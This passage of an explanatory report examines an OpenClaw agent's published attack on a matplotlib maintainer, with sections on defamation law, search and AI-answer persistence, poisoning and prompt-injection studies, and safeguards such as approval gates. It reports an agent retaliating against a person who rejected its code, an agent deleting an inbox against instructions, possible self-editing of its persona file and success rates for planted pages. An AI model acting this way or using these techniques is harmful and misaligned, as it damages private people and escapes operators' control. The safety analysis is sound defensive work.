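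Americans have a constitutional right to speak anonymously, so courts first test the claim. The main tests differ in how much proof they require.

- **Good faith.** Some courts, notably in Virginia, have asked mainly whether the target has a genuine basis for the claim and needs the name.
- ***Dendrite v. Doe* (New Jersey, 2001).** The target must try to notify the poster, quote the exact statements, and provide evidence for each element of the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the poster's right to anonymity.
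- ***Doe v. Cahill* (Delaware, 2005).** The target must try to notify the poster and produce enough evidence to survive a request for judgment without a trial, except on matters that only the poster could know.

In *Cahill*, the Delaware Supreme Court refused a town councilman's request for the name of a blogger who had called him paranoid and accused him of mental deterioration, because no reasonable reader would take the posts as statements of fact. A judge could easily view the accusation that Shambaugh was insecure the same way and refuse to have its author named. Courts in California, where GitHub is based, also ask for evidence of a valid claim, and a target from another state who fails to provide it may have to pay the other side's legal fees.

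It's debatable whether this protection should apply to an agent's article. An operator who says they neither wrote nor read it has little speech of their own to protect. But a judge can't know whether that is true before identifying the operator, and many people could use software to publish their own views. Courts will probably apply their usual tests.

Some operators will remain out of reach. An American subpoena has little force over a host in a country that doesn't cooperate, and an operator who runs an open model on their own computer needs no account with a model provider. A throwaway email address, a prepaid card and a VPN that keeps no logs can block the other ways of tracing the operator. MJ Rathbun's operator left more traces. If the operator paid for access to the models, each provider may have a billing record, but the target would have to find out which companies to ask.

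### Time limits

The search has to be quick because the time to sue is limited. Most American states follow the single-publication rule, under which a web page counts as published once, when it first goes online, however many people read it later. Shambaugh's year to sue therefore normally runs from 11 February 2026, even if the article stays up for a decade. In England, each sale counted as a new publication after 1849, when the Duke of Brunswick sent a servant to buy a 17-year-old newspaper and successfully sued over that sale. The Defamation Act 2013 replaced this with a single-publication rule for the same publisher, although judges can extend the deadline.

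A claimant who sues an unknown operator as "John Doe" may lose the claim if the operator stays hidden for a year, even if the suit was filed on time. Several federal appeals courts, including the one that covers Colorado, have held that a claimant who simply didn't know the defendant's name can't add it after the deadline. California's state courts are more lenient.

A substantially new version of an article can start a new limitation period, though a small correction or a link to the original usually doesn't. An agent might rewrite its accusations every month without being asked, and each substantially new version would give the target another year to sue. European rights to have inaccurate personal data corrected or erased don't depend on when the page first appeared.

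### One complaint in two legal systems

Suppose an agent falsely claims on a code host that a maintainer took $5,000 to merge a competitor's code. The maintainer has bank statements and project records that help disprove the claim. The timings below are invented.

In the American version, the maintainer complains on the first day, and the host replies that it doesn't judge such disputes, as Section 230 allows. Two weeks later the maintainer sues the unknown operator as John Doe. The judge orders notice sent to the agent's account, and the agent replies that it stands by its reporting. The reply has no legal effect because an agent can't appear in court. The judge finds the evidence strong enough to allow a subpoena. By the fourth month the host and a server company have supplied the operator's name, and the maintainer adds it to the lawsuit.

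An embarrassed operator would probably delete the article. If the operator ignored the lawsuit instead, the maintainer could win a default judgment, but the article might stay up. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer had won a default judgment over negative reviews, and the California Supreme Court held that she couldn't use the judgment to force Yelp to remove them. Many hosts would comply with such a judgment anyway, but in California the article's host could refuse.

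In the European version, the maintainer lives in Germany and sends the host a notice with the article's address, the reasons it is illegal and the same documents. German courts expect a host in this position to ask the account holder for a response. The agent again insists that it is right but offers no evidence. The host removes the article in the second week because it is risky to leave up a specific accusation of bribery when there are documents against it. The host then has to give the account holder its reasons. If the host is a large enough platform, the account holder has six months to appeal, and an agent with access to the account might well file the appeal on its own.

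If the host refuses, the maintainer can go to an out-of-court dispute body, whose decision doesn't bind the host, or sue in Germany, where the host can no longer claim that it didn't know. A German judgment might not be enough if the host has no assets in Europe, because the SPEECH Act, a US law from 2010, bars US courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment against a host that Section 230 would have protected.

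If the agent had written only that the maintainer was insecure, both the American and the German host would probably refuse to remove the post. The American host would not need to consider whether the remark was true, and the German host could reasonably decide that it was an opinion.

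## How accusations persist in search results and AI answers

A host that deletes an agent's article removes only one copy of the accusation. Archives and news sites may keep others, and an AI system can repeat the accusation to people who never saw the article.

### What survives deletion

A search engine searches a stored index, not the live web. Its crawler, the program that visits pages and copies their text, may take days or weeks to return to a deleted page. Until then, a search for Shambaugh's name could still show the article's title and a line or two of its text. This is usually the shortest-lived trace, because the result disappears once the crawler finds the page missing.

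Copies of an article can outlast the original. MJ Rathbun's website was a set of files in Git, the version-control system that GitHub is built around. Git keeps every earlier version of a project, so a deleted article stays in the history, where anyone can open it. The owner can rewrite that history, but this doesn't affect web archives or copies of the project that other people have already made. This may be why The Register reported that the article was gone while a copy remained on GitHub.

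News reports can hardly explain an attack without repeating some of it. 404 Media quoted the opening of the agent's article, including Shambaugh's name, in a story mainly about something else. Such reports usually add the context the agent left out, so they help Shambaugh with anyone who reads past the headline. But they appear on well-known sites, which search engines tend to rank highly, and they would stay up even if the agent's website went offline.

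A language model may also learn an accusation from the web pages it is trained on, and deleting a page afterwards does not change the model. A single blog post probably has little effect, though. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that models answered factual questions much more accurately when many documents in their training data covered the subject. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 planted documents could teach models of several sizes to produce gibberish after an unusual phrase, but this is weak evidence about whether a model would come to accept a claim about a person.

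For most targets, the more immediate danger is retrieval, in which an AI system searches for documents and reads them before it answers. A single page is enough for an accusation to appear in an answer, and the system can find that page within a day.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose a recruiter gives an AI assistant Shambaugh's name and asks, "Is this applicant trustworthy?" The assistant would typically go through four steps, and it can lose a warning or correction at any of them.

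1. The model turns the question into search terms, such as the applicant's name plus "controversy". The agent's article has Shambaugh's full name in its title. The title of the agent's apology is "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned", so a search for his name is less likely to find it.
2. The search engine ranks the pages it knows and returns perhaps ten, each with a title, an address and a short preview. A correction on a separate page has to earn its own place among them.
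3. The model opens some of the pages. It can't read those that block AI systems, and it may receive only the beginning of a long one. It can therefore miss a note at the bottom of an article, or a statement elsewhere on the site that the author is a machine.
4. The model condenses what it has read into a few sentences. "An AI agent accused him of prejudice after he rejected its code" can become "he has faced accusations of prejudice", which is accurate but omits what the recruiter needs in order to judge it.

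The third step is a particular problem for Shambaugh because his own blog, The Shamblog, blocks AI systems. He wrote there that he had spent some time trying to turn the block off but couldn't work out how. An assistant might therefore read the accusations in full but see only a preview of his reply. Many other sites are just as hard for software to read. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) stored ordinary search results for an experiment and found that about 30% of them gave only preview text, because of paywalls and measures against automated copying.

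The recruiter could still open the sources. But in the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, BBC journalist Thomas Germain said that people tend to take AI answers at face value. He added that Google's traffic to other sites had fallen by as much as 70% for certain kinds of search since its AI Overviews appeared.

### The Ars Technica article

Within two days of the attack, AI had produced a new falsehood about Shambaugh, and a respected news outlet had published it. On the afternoon of Friday 13 February, Ars Technica ran an article about the case by Benj Edwards, its senior AI reporter, and Kyle Orland, its senior gaming editor. It included quotations, attributed to Shambaugh's blog, that he had never written. In these he supposedly warned that false content could become "part of a persistent public record" and predicted that "the boundary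 between human intent and machine output" would become harder to trace. Nobody at Ars had contacted him. He pointed out the quotations on his blog and asked for a correction and an explanation.

Ars removed the article later that Friday, according to 404 Media. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal two days later, but a forum post by a long-time staff member, which a reader copied onto The Shamblog, supports the earlier date. TheWrap may be giving the date of the editor's note, which Ars published on 15 February. Editor-in-chief Ken Fisher wrote in the note that an AI tool had generated the quotations and called this a "serious failure of our standards". He apologised to readers and said that Ars had also apologised to Shambaugh and had found no other cases in a review of recent work.

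Edwards took full responsibility on Bluesky the same day. According to Dupré in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, Edwards said he was working from bed with a fever and tried to use an experimental tool, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, to extract exact quotations for an outline. When the tool failed, he said, he asked ChatGPT why, and in the process mistook a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words for the original. He also said that he and Orland had written the article's text themselves and that Orland had no part in the error. Ars closed its review on 27 February, and Dupré reports that it dismissed Edwards.

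Techdirt links the failure to the block on Shambaugh's blog, which was also Shambaugh's first guess. Edwards's account fits this only partly. To paraphrase the blog, the chatbot must have had its text, perhaps because Edwards pasted it in. Without the text, it was making the quotations up. The difference matters because journalists mistook paraphrases for quotations long before AI, while invented quotations from a page the software couldn't read are a newer kind of error.

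According to The Shamblog, some people took the retraction's wording, "this story did not meet our standards", to mean that the facts of the wider story were in doubt. Shambaugh asked Ars to restore the article's full text and state the specific reason for withdrawing it. His blog also links to an archived copy of the article, so the invented quotations are still available despite the retraction.

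The episode shows how quickly a second false statement about the same person can enter the public record, this time in a source that readers trust far more than an agent's blog. But the invented quotations didn't repeat the agent's accusations, and no AI system found the attack and repeated it as fact. A reporter and an editor at Ars both accepted responsibility by name within two days, contrary to a comment on The Shamblog that neither fabrication was traceable to a responsible human. The comment came from an OpenClaw agent called Ember, whose operator posted it. Shambaugh also contrasted the two cases on accountability, and thought Ars's correction showed the normal system of trust and reputation working.

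Errors built on one another in atoms.dev's *When Algorithms Go Rogue* (14 February 2026), which reads as though a language model had assembled it from fragments of the story. In this version, the victim is called Shamir, and his own AI assistant, Sham, publishes a hit piece on his blog. The page has no references. It does Shambaugh little harm, since it gets his name wrong and doesn't repeat the charge of prejudice, but an AI system that retrieved it would get an account in which nearly every important detail is false.

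### One planted page

Germain's test for the BBC in February 2026 shows how little it can take to change an AI answer. He published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets few visitors. It ranked him first in an invented South Dakota contest. The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026) reports that this took him about 20 minutes. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the ranking as fact, though Anthropic's Claude reportedly was not. Germain made a second page about traffic police skilled at hula-hooping. When Scientific American's interviewer searched for the subject while talking to him, Google's AI Overview described officers who don't exist.

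Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival page that ranked her first in a later contest, but the AI system she tested kept naming Germain as champion. Germain thinks the main reason was that other pages now mentioned his victory, including his own BBC article, which said it was false. The Donut found on 24 February that the hoax still worked on Google's AI Overviews, after the BBC had exposed it. If Germain is right, an article debunking an accusation can help keep it alive, because a search engine may treat the article as further evidence that the subject matters. However, his explanation is only a guess about one failed attempt.

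Germain succeeded partly because nobody else had written about hot-dog contests for technology journalists. Little has been written about most private people either. If a search for a maintainer's name finds only a staff page and a result from a local running race, an agent's article about them becomes one of three relevant pages, and the only one that describes their character. A model also probably learned nothing about them in training that it could compare with the article.

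Shambaugh is now much better protected. His four posts, the news coverage and later profiles such as *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* all describe the attack as a response to a rejected code change, and a search is likely to find at least one of them. But he has this protection only because the case became famous, and an agent's next target may have no such coverage.

### How many pages it takes

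Earlier research had suggested that a few documents could be enough to change an AI's answer. In *PoisonedRAG*, first released in 2024, Zou and colleagues planted five passages for each question in databases containing millions of texts. The models then gave the answer the researchers wanted about 90% of the time. But the researchers put their passages straight into the database, whereas an agent's article has to compete with the rest of the web.

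Chen and colleagues ran a test closer to an ordinary search. They asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced one or three of the top search results with pages promoting a particular product or service. An attack succeeded if the model's answer recommended the promoted product or service.

| What the researchers planted | Success rate, average of 13 models | Success rate, Gemini 3 Flash |
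|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the AI | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false preview of a neutral page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three pages in which later ones cite earlier ones | 37.2% | 65.9% |

Across all six kinds of attack, the success rate was 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so rates may differ for their successors.

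The researchers then varied the number of planted pages for Gemini 3 Flash. When the pages appeared to come from independent sources, the attack succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a page or changing its position in the list made little difference. MJ Rathbun's posts all came from one author on one site, so they should count mostly as repetition. But an agent could easily write a second and third article in different voices on different sites. News coverage might also create a false impression of agreement, if a model treats five sites that mention an accusation of prejudice as independent sources when all five got it from the same article.

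GPT-5.4-mini ran few searches, which suggested to the researchers that it relied on information from its training. This may explain why it did well on a question about retirement accounts, but it wouldn't help with one about a private person. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead flagged planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining ones. This could work for a question about a person too, provided that some pages remain. But in a separate test on add-ons for OpenClaw, with no planted pages, the model denied in 8 of 10 cases that OpenClaw or its add-ons were genuine. A model that rejects genuine information this often might dismiss a true correction along with a false accusation.

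Even when planted pages that cited one another failed to make the model recommend the product, they shifted its answer noticeably in that direction 15% of the time. In a report on a job applicant, a similar shift might turn "no concerns" into "some controversy". An earlier study, *SafeSearch* (2025), compared an agent's answers with and without access to Google. With search, the agent became more willing to accept risky medical treatments, often because it had read unreliable pages such as anecdotal blogs.

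Chen and colleagues made sure that the search returned their planted pages, so they measured only how often models accept such pages. The overall risk also depends on how often a search finds them. Suppose a search finds the attack on an applicant 20% of the time, and the model accepts what it finds 31% of the time. The accusation would then affect about 6% of reports on the applicant. If the model accepts it only 0.8% of the time, the figure falls to about one report in 600. Both acceptance rates come from product recommendations. A model might repeat accusations against people less readily, or it might mention every accusation it finds for completeness.

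### Whether a hiring tool would side with "a fellow AI"

In his first post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh imagined his next employer asking ChatGPT to review his application. He asked whether it would find the agent's article, "sympathize with a fellow AI" and report that he was a prejudiced hypocrite. For this to happen, the model would have to find the article through a search and accept its claims as true. A hiring tool that only compares a CV with a job description doesn't search the web, so it would never find the article.

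AI-written text may be slightly more likely to be found. Many AI systems use a retriever, a program that scores how well each passage matches a question. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections of human-written passages paired with AI-written versions of similar meaning. Five of the retrievers had been trained mainly on passages that people had labelled as relevant to a question. All five favoured the AI-written versions in every collection, though some differences were too small to be statistically significant. The other eight gave mixed results.

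Huang and colleagues argue that the training labels cause this preference. Passages that people label as relevant tend to have more predictable wording and more specific terms than other passages. AI-written text has the same features, so a retriever can learn to reward the style. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, also conclude that the preference comes from training. In their tests, the retriever Contriever favoured human text, but a version trained on a widely used set of labelled passages favoured AI text. They doubt that predictable wording explains the change, because their measure of it matched relevance about as well as chance. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that keyword search is less consistent in which kind of text it prefers.

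These experiments compare passages that mean nearly the same thing, and they don't use commercial search engines, which also use signals such as links and a site's reputation. The agent's article and Shambaugh's reply differ in content far more than in style. A preference for AI prose might determine which of two otherwise equal pages ranks higher, but it is unlikely to put an unknown agent's blog above a national newspaper.

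The best-known evidence on what models do with text they have read comes from *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), which asked models to choose between two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by a model. When GPT-4 had written the AI version, the models chose it 89% of the time, while human judges chose it 36% of the time. The gap was smaller for scientific papers (78% against 61%) and films (70% against 58%). Only 13 people took part as judges, and the models are now several generations old.

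The models' preference for AI-written text may not come from recognising an AI author, as Yu (2025) points out in a published reply, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*. Nobody told the models who had written each text. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) re-analysed 21,828 of the choices to see whether each model gave extra preference to its own writing. The estimated advantage was about two percentage points, which was not clearly different from zero. The data could reliably have revealed an advantage of about 3.4 points, so any such extra preference is small compared with the models' general preference for AI-written text.

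In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers attributed statements to a person, to an AI or to nobody, and models rated how far they agreed with them. Overall, the models agreed slightly less with statements attributed to an AI than with those attributed to a person. OpenAI's o3-mini agreed more with statements attributed to a person or an AI than with unattributed ones, but by less than one percentage point.

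These results give little support to the idea of AI solidarity. A hiring tool might give the article slightly less weight if it identifies the author as an agent. If it doesn't, the fluent style could still influence it, which is a reason to worry about summaries that leave out the author. However, none of the experiments tested how a model judges an accusation against a real person, and a model's preference for an advertisement doesn't show that it would accept a charge of prejudice.

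### Shambaugh's own trials

Shambaugh reported on The Shamblog that when he asked several chatbots to research his situation, their safety filters often ended the conversation at once. He thought this was because the subject was so sensitive. Two readers suggested another cause for the failures with Claude. Onlookers had posted a string throughout the GitHub pages connected with MJ Rathbun, the same one a Wikipedia editor later used to stop the agent Tom. The string would stop any Claude model that opened one of those pages, whether or not the subject was sensitive. One of the readers, Kim Bruning, said there were also many attempts at prompt injection, which is text meant to command any AI that reads it.

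The planted string is a good explanation for Claude's failures if Claude read those pages during the failed conversations, but it wouldn't explain why another company's chatbot stopped. Shambaugh didn't publish transcripts or say how often each chatbot failed, so his trials can't separate the two causes. Repeating the question with web access switched off would help separate them, because the string could then have no effect.

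For a job applicant, a conversation that breaks off might be as bad as a hostile answer. A tool that checks the story on GitHub could stop when it reads the string that onlookers posted there, while one that relies on second-hand summaries would carry on. A busy recruiter might then treat the failed check as a warning sign, even though the onlookers had nothing against the applicant.

A better test would give several AI systems the same application under Shambaugh's name and under an invented name, with web search on and off. For each answer, the researchers would record whether the system opened the agent's article, mentioned the accusation, said that an AI agent had made it, and changed its recommendation. A system could find the article, explain where the accusation came from, and still recommend Shambaugh. In that case the search would have done him no harm, and might have helped him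 if the recruiter was going to look up his name later.

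## What could prevent or repair the harm

Nobody can fully withdraw an accusation once it has reached archives, news reports and AI answers, so stopping an attack before publication is much easier than repairing the harm afterward. In the matplotlib case, the operator was best placed to stop it but had told the agent not to ask.

| Measure | Who has to act | Would it have changed the matplotlib case? | Main cost |
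|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before posting | Operator, or OpenClaw through its defaults | Probably, if the operator had read the draft | Interruptions and delays |
| A private blog | Operator | Yes, for the article itself | Almost none |
| A locked persona file | Operator | Only if the agent had added the combative line | The agent adapts less |
| Refusal by the model | Model provider | Possibly | Some refusals of fair criticism |
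| A project ban on agents | Maintainers | No, a similar rule already applied | Work to enforce it |
| A cap on open pull requests | Maintainers | No | Little |
| Pull requests from collaborators only | Maintainers | Probably | It shuts out beginners |
| A traceable operator | Hosts or lawmakers | Perhaps a faster removal | Less anonymity |
| A correction on the article itself | Agent or operator | It would have reduced the harm | Almost none |
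| Delisting from search | Search engine | Probably not, for an American | The page stays online |

### Asking before publishing

OpenClaw can now make an agent wait for permission. OpenClaw's *Plugin permission requests* explains that a plugin (a software add-on) can pause an action the model has chosen and ask the operator to approve it. The operator has two minutes to answer by default, and ten at most. If the operator denies the request or doesn't answer in time, the software blocks the action. A plugin can also mark the action as an "external-post", which shows the operator where the text would go and whether the public could read it.

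This is much stronger than a line in the persona file, because it doesn't rely on the model to comply. Willison quotes a user who had told OpenClaw to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete their inbox. They couldn't stop it from their phone and had to run to the computer.

Hex's *OpenClaw 2026.3.28* dates the feature to 29 March, more than six weeks after the article about Shambaugh. The feature works only if a plugin asks for permission. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, an agent's commands run without approval by default unless they run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment. OpenClaw described the same default in May, calling it "YOLO mode". MJ Rathbun published with ordinary Git commands, so an agent on these settings could publish the same article today without approval. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has stricter controls. Its *Permission modes* page describes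 a default mode that reviews every action, along with rules that block particular actions in any mode.

An operator who wants stricter settings has to choose them carefully. OpenClaw can restrict an agent to a list of approved programs, but the sample list in its documentation includes Git, which an agent can use to publish an article as easily as to submit a bug fix. For coding agents, OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommends having an automatic reviewer check commands that aren't on the list, and the reviewer may approve those of low or medium risk. Adding a text file to the agent's own website poses little technical risk, so a reviewer that checks for danger to the computer might well approve it. OpenClaw's security guidance assumes one trusted operator, which is reasonable for a personal assistant but does little to protect a stranger the assistant writes about.

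MJ Rathbun's operator, who wanted fewer messages from the agent, also probably would not have read an approval request properly. OpenClaw limits the description in a request to 512 characters, less than a tenth of the article's length, so the operator might have seen only that the agent wanted to publish a blog post. A better request would name the person and quote the harshest sentence about them.

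Requiring approval for every text that names a person would be impractical for a coding agent, since nearly every comment on a pull request addresses somebody by username. A narrower rule could require approval only for new web pages that name someone. It would have caught an article with Shambaugh's name in the title, but not one that called him only "the maintainer who closed my request".

A private blog would have been simpler still. The operator used the blog as a progress report, so nobody else needed to read it. The agent could still have put its accusations in a comment on the pull request, but matplotlib's maintainers could have hidden that comment, whereas they had no control over the agent's website.

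### Locking the persona and relying on the model

ClawDocs' unofficial *SOUL.md Guide* gives a command that makes the persona file read-only. The command is meant mainly to protect against outside attackers, including those behind a campaign that planted hidden instructions in these files. It does little to stop the agent itself, which can usually reverse the command if it runs under the account that owns the file. Making a different user account the file's owner would lock it reliably.

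Locking the file would have made a difference in the matplotlib case only if the agent itself had added "Don't stand down", and nobody knows whether it did. Automatically saving a dated copy after each edit would have been more useful, because it would have settled that question. As of November 2026, OpenClaw's default file is still described to the agent as "yours to evolve". The file also includes an instruction to inform the user of any change, but the agent may ignore that instruction too.

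A refusal by the model would have prevented the harm even if the operator was paying no attention. Refusing was difficult, however, because each step towards the article was a normal task. The best time to refuse may be just before publication, when the model can check the finished article and see that it names a volunteer and guesses at his motives. Better training may help. In simulations, Claude Mythos 5.1 attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5, though the simulations did not involve writing about people. But improvements to new models don't help when an operator runs an older open model at home.

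### Project rules and GitHub's new settings

Matplotlib already required a human in the loop when the agent, MJ Rathbun, submitted its code. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes Shambaugh's remark that closing the request "was routine", but enforcing this rule triggered the attack. Matplotlib has since made its rules clearer and asks contributors to disclose any use of AI. It also warns that it may ban people who harm the project through irresponsible use of AI, or report them to GitHub, but a ban would not have stopped MJ Rathbun from writing on its own site.

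Other projects have adopted similar rules. Numba's *AI Tool Use Policy* bans agents that act in its spaces without human approval, including a GitHub agent based on Claude. NumPy's *AI Policy* makes people responsible for any code they submit and forbids them to generate comments automatically. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reviewed 50 documents about how software projects are responding to coding agents and found that restricting contributions was the most commonly adopted response. Rust's reviewers may close pull requests that break its AI policy "no questions asked". The browser project Ladybird takes code only from its own maintainers, and the terminal program Ghostty automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for.

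Automatic closure might have protected Shambaugh better than a written rule could, because no individual would have rejected the agent's code. An agent could still look up who runs the project and blame them. But the matplotlib article used Shambaugh's closing comment and his record of contributions, and a standard automated message would have given the agent less material.

Some projects also address agents directly, through text hidden from people viewing the page. Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text aimed at AI in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* They found 345 defensive examples, written to keep agents away from parts meant for humans, make them identify themselves, or trap them. MJ Rathbun's website already identified it as an agent, so a demand to identify itself would have added little. An instruction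 not to take beginners' tasks might have worked if the agent had read and obeyed it.

GitHub added several settings during the year that let projects limit outside contributions. On 13 February, two days after the article, GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced that projects could turn pull requests off or accept them only from collaborators, meaning people with permission to change the code. On 17 June, GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) announced a cap on how many pull requests an outsider can have open in a project at once. Maintainers can exempt people they trust. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026) reports a setting, also from June, that allows only collaborators to open issues. Since August, an organisation has been able to set one cap for all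 of its projects, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

A cap on open pull requests would not have helped Shambaugh, because the agent needed only one. Caps are meant to reduce volume, which is a real problem. Treude and Baltes cite GitHub's figure of more than 17 million pull requests a month from agents in June, and in GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, Vincent Koc of OpenClaw says the project had to build its own bots to fight spam. An agent's requests count towards its user's cap, but the cap applies to each project separately, so an agent with a limit of two could still have 400 requests open across 200 projects. GitHub says it is exploring controls that work across projects.

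Accepting pull requests only from collaborators would have kept the agent's code out and probably prevented the quarrel. But it would also have shut out the newcomers for whom Shambaugh had written up the task. Treude and Baltes warn that restrictions may give outsiders fewer chances to learn from reviews and earn a project's trust. They also found no evidence in the documents they studied that any of the measures improves reviewing.

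Borgquite, a reader of The Shamblog, suggested charging agents $100 in bitcoin for each request, reasoning that operators would then hesitate to run them. Another reader worried that a determined agent might extort the money from someone. Operators could also avoid the fee by having their agents pose as human.

### Tying an agent to its operator

Shambaugh thinks agents are hard to hold accountable partly because operators can freely copy or replace them. Banning one account achieves little if the operator can start another agent the same day. He therefore wants a way to trace each agent to the person responsible for it.

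GitHub's terms already require a human to set up any automated account, accept the terms on its behalf, provide a valid email address and take responsibility for what it does. GitHub's corporate terms contained this rule by July 2025, before the matplotlib case. But a real name is optional on a free account, and the email address doesn't tell the target of an attack who runs the account.

Researchers have proposed stricter systems. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues suggest extending the standards that already let people log in to one website with an account from another. A system of this kind could work as follows:

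1. The operator proves who they are to an identity provider, such as a bank or a large technology company.
2. The provider issues a digital credential that links the agent to the operator and states what the agent may do.
3. The agent presents the credential when it opens an account or posts, and the host checks that it is genuine.
4. The host labels the account as an agent's, and the operator's name stays private unless a court orders its release.

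A label would have changed little in the matplotlib case, because Shambaugh knew from the start that he was dealing with an agent. A way to reach the operator would have helped more. The operator came forward six days after the article appeared, and a message on the first day might have led them to remove it. GitHub could have forwarded a complaint to the account's email address without anyone having to name the operator, although the agent had its own accounts and might have been the only one reading the inbox. Hosts could fix that by requiring a contact address whose inbox the agent can't open.

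The Shamblog describes a test Shambaugh devised for anyone claiming to be the agent's operator. The person would send him a unique key, then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that they controlled the account without revealing who they were.

Privacy is a serious objection to stronger measures. A registry of operators could leak, and it might expose dissidents or employees who use software to publish under a pseudonym. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that required names on campaign leaflets, so a US law requiring every operator to publicly sign their agent's posts would probably face a constitutional challenge. Keeping the name private until a court asks for it reduces this problem but does not remove it. Public naming can also cause harm, as when the agent Tom gave Wikipedia editors the name of its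 alleged operator.

The other main objection is that an operator who wants to attack someone can run the agent through an ordinary human account without applying for a credential. Hosts could restrict every account that lacks one, but that would burden anonymous people as well as agents. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposes a way for people to prove online that they are human without revealing who they are, but a person could still lend their credential to an agent.

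Identifying operators through a registration rule would mainly influence careless ones, who might well comply and watch their agents more closely as a result. MJ Rathbun's operator seems to have been careless rather than malicious.

### Replies and corrections

Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack drafting his reply, hoping to "smother the reputational poisoning with the truth". He thinks this worked, at least for now, but he was unusually well prepared, and he wrote that "the next thousand people won't be ready". He already followed OpenClaw, so he recognised that the article came from a machine rather than an obsessive person who might come after him. He had also asked data brokers to remove his personal information and had frozen his credit reports.

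The agent's apology did much less than it could have, because the agent published it as a separate post and left the original online. Anyone who followed an old link saw the accusations without the apology. The agent could have used the same few commands to replace the article with a retraction at the same address, so every existing link would have led to the correction. News sites often put corrections on the original page for this reason. An operator should still check such a correction, since the agent could restore the article in a later session.

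### Removal and delisting

GitHub's terms let it remove content that breaks the law or its own policies, even if the law doesn't require it to act on a complaint. Removal would not have affected any copies elsewhere.

European law also lets people ask a search engine to stop showing a page when somebody searches for their name. This right comes from *Google Spain* (2014). A Spanish man, Mario Costeja González, objected that searches for his name still led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of property to pay his debts. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Google had to remove links to information that had become inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, unless the public had a stronger interest in finding it. The notices stayed on the newspaper's site, and people could still find them by searching for other words.

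A 2022 judgment, *TU and RE v Google*, is closer to an agent's attack because it deals with inaccurate information. Two people in the investment business asked Google to delist articles that criticised their companies. Press reports had accused the website that published the articles of committing blackmail by offering to delete negative stories for money. The court held that people who make such a request must provide evidence that the information, or a significant part of it, is manifestly inaccurate, but don't need to win a lawsuit against the publisher first. The search engine has to delist the page if the evidence is clear, but it doesn't have to investigate. If the evidence isn't clear, it can refuse, and the person can go to a data protection authority or a court.

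If an agent falsely accused a European maintainer of taking a bribe, the maintainer could use this judgment, provided they had documents to disprove the claim. It would help much less against the matplotlib article, because no document can show that an accusation that someone is insecure is manifestly inaccurate. Shambaugh also lives in the United States, which has no comparable general right. Even when a European request succeeds, EU law doesn't require Google to delist the page worldwide, as the court held in 2019.

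### Corrections inside AI products

An AI company can stop false claims about a person by blocking every answer that contains their name, but this also blocks accurate answers about them and anyone else with the same name. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off its replies when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely said he went to prison for bribery.

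When an AI assistant repeats an accusation it retrieved from a web page, the company that runs the assistant can block that page as a source and leave other information about the person available. It must also find and block copies of the page, and someone has to decide whether the complaint is justified. Where that is unclear, the assistant could at least tell users that an AI agent wrote the accusation and that the target disputes it. If the model learned the accusation in training, the company has to filter the assistant's answers or retrain the model.

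Website hosts could also make it easier for people like Shambaugh to lift a block that stops AI systems from reading their side of the story.

### Why Shambaugh wanted the account kept

Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, to preserve a public record of what happened. He used the account's public history to establish the 59 hours of activity. Without that history, readers would have had only his word and the operator's. Other targets can compare their own cases with the record, and researchers can use it to check the accuracy of later reports.

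But a public record also lets search engines and AI systems keep finding the accusations. Since April 2026, GitHub's terms have expressly allowed it to train AI models on content users post, so an article preserved there as evidence could become training material.

A host could replace the page containing an agent's attack with a notice and keep the original for the target, courts and approved researchers. GitHub plans to handle a milder problem, unwanted pull requests, in a similar way by letting maintainers archive them. Archiving hides a pull request from the normal list but keeps it available to the project's administrators. GitHub chose this over deletion because some organisations must keep records and many maintainers want the context. European data protection law generally allows a company to keep data that somebody needs for a legal claim, even when the company would otherwise have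 to erase it.

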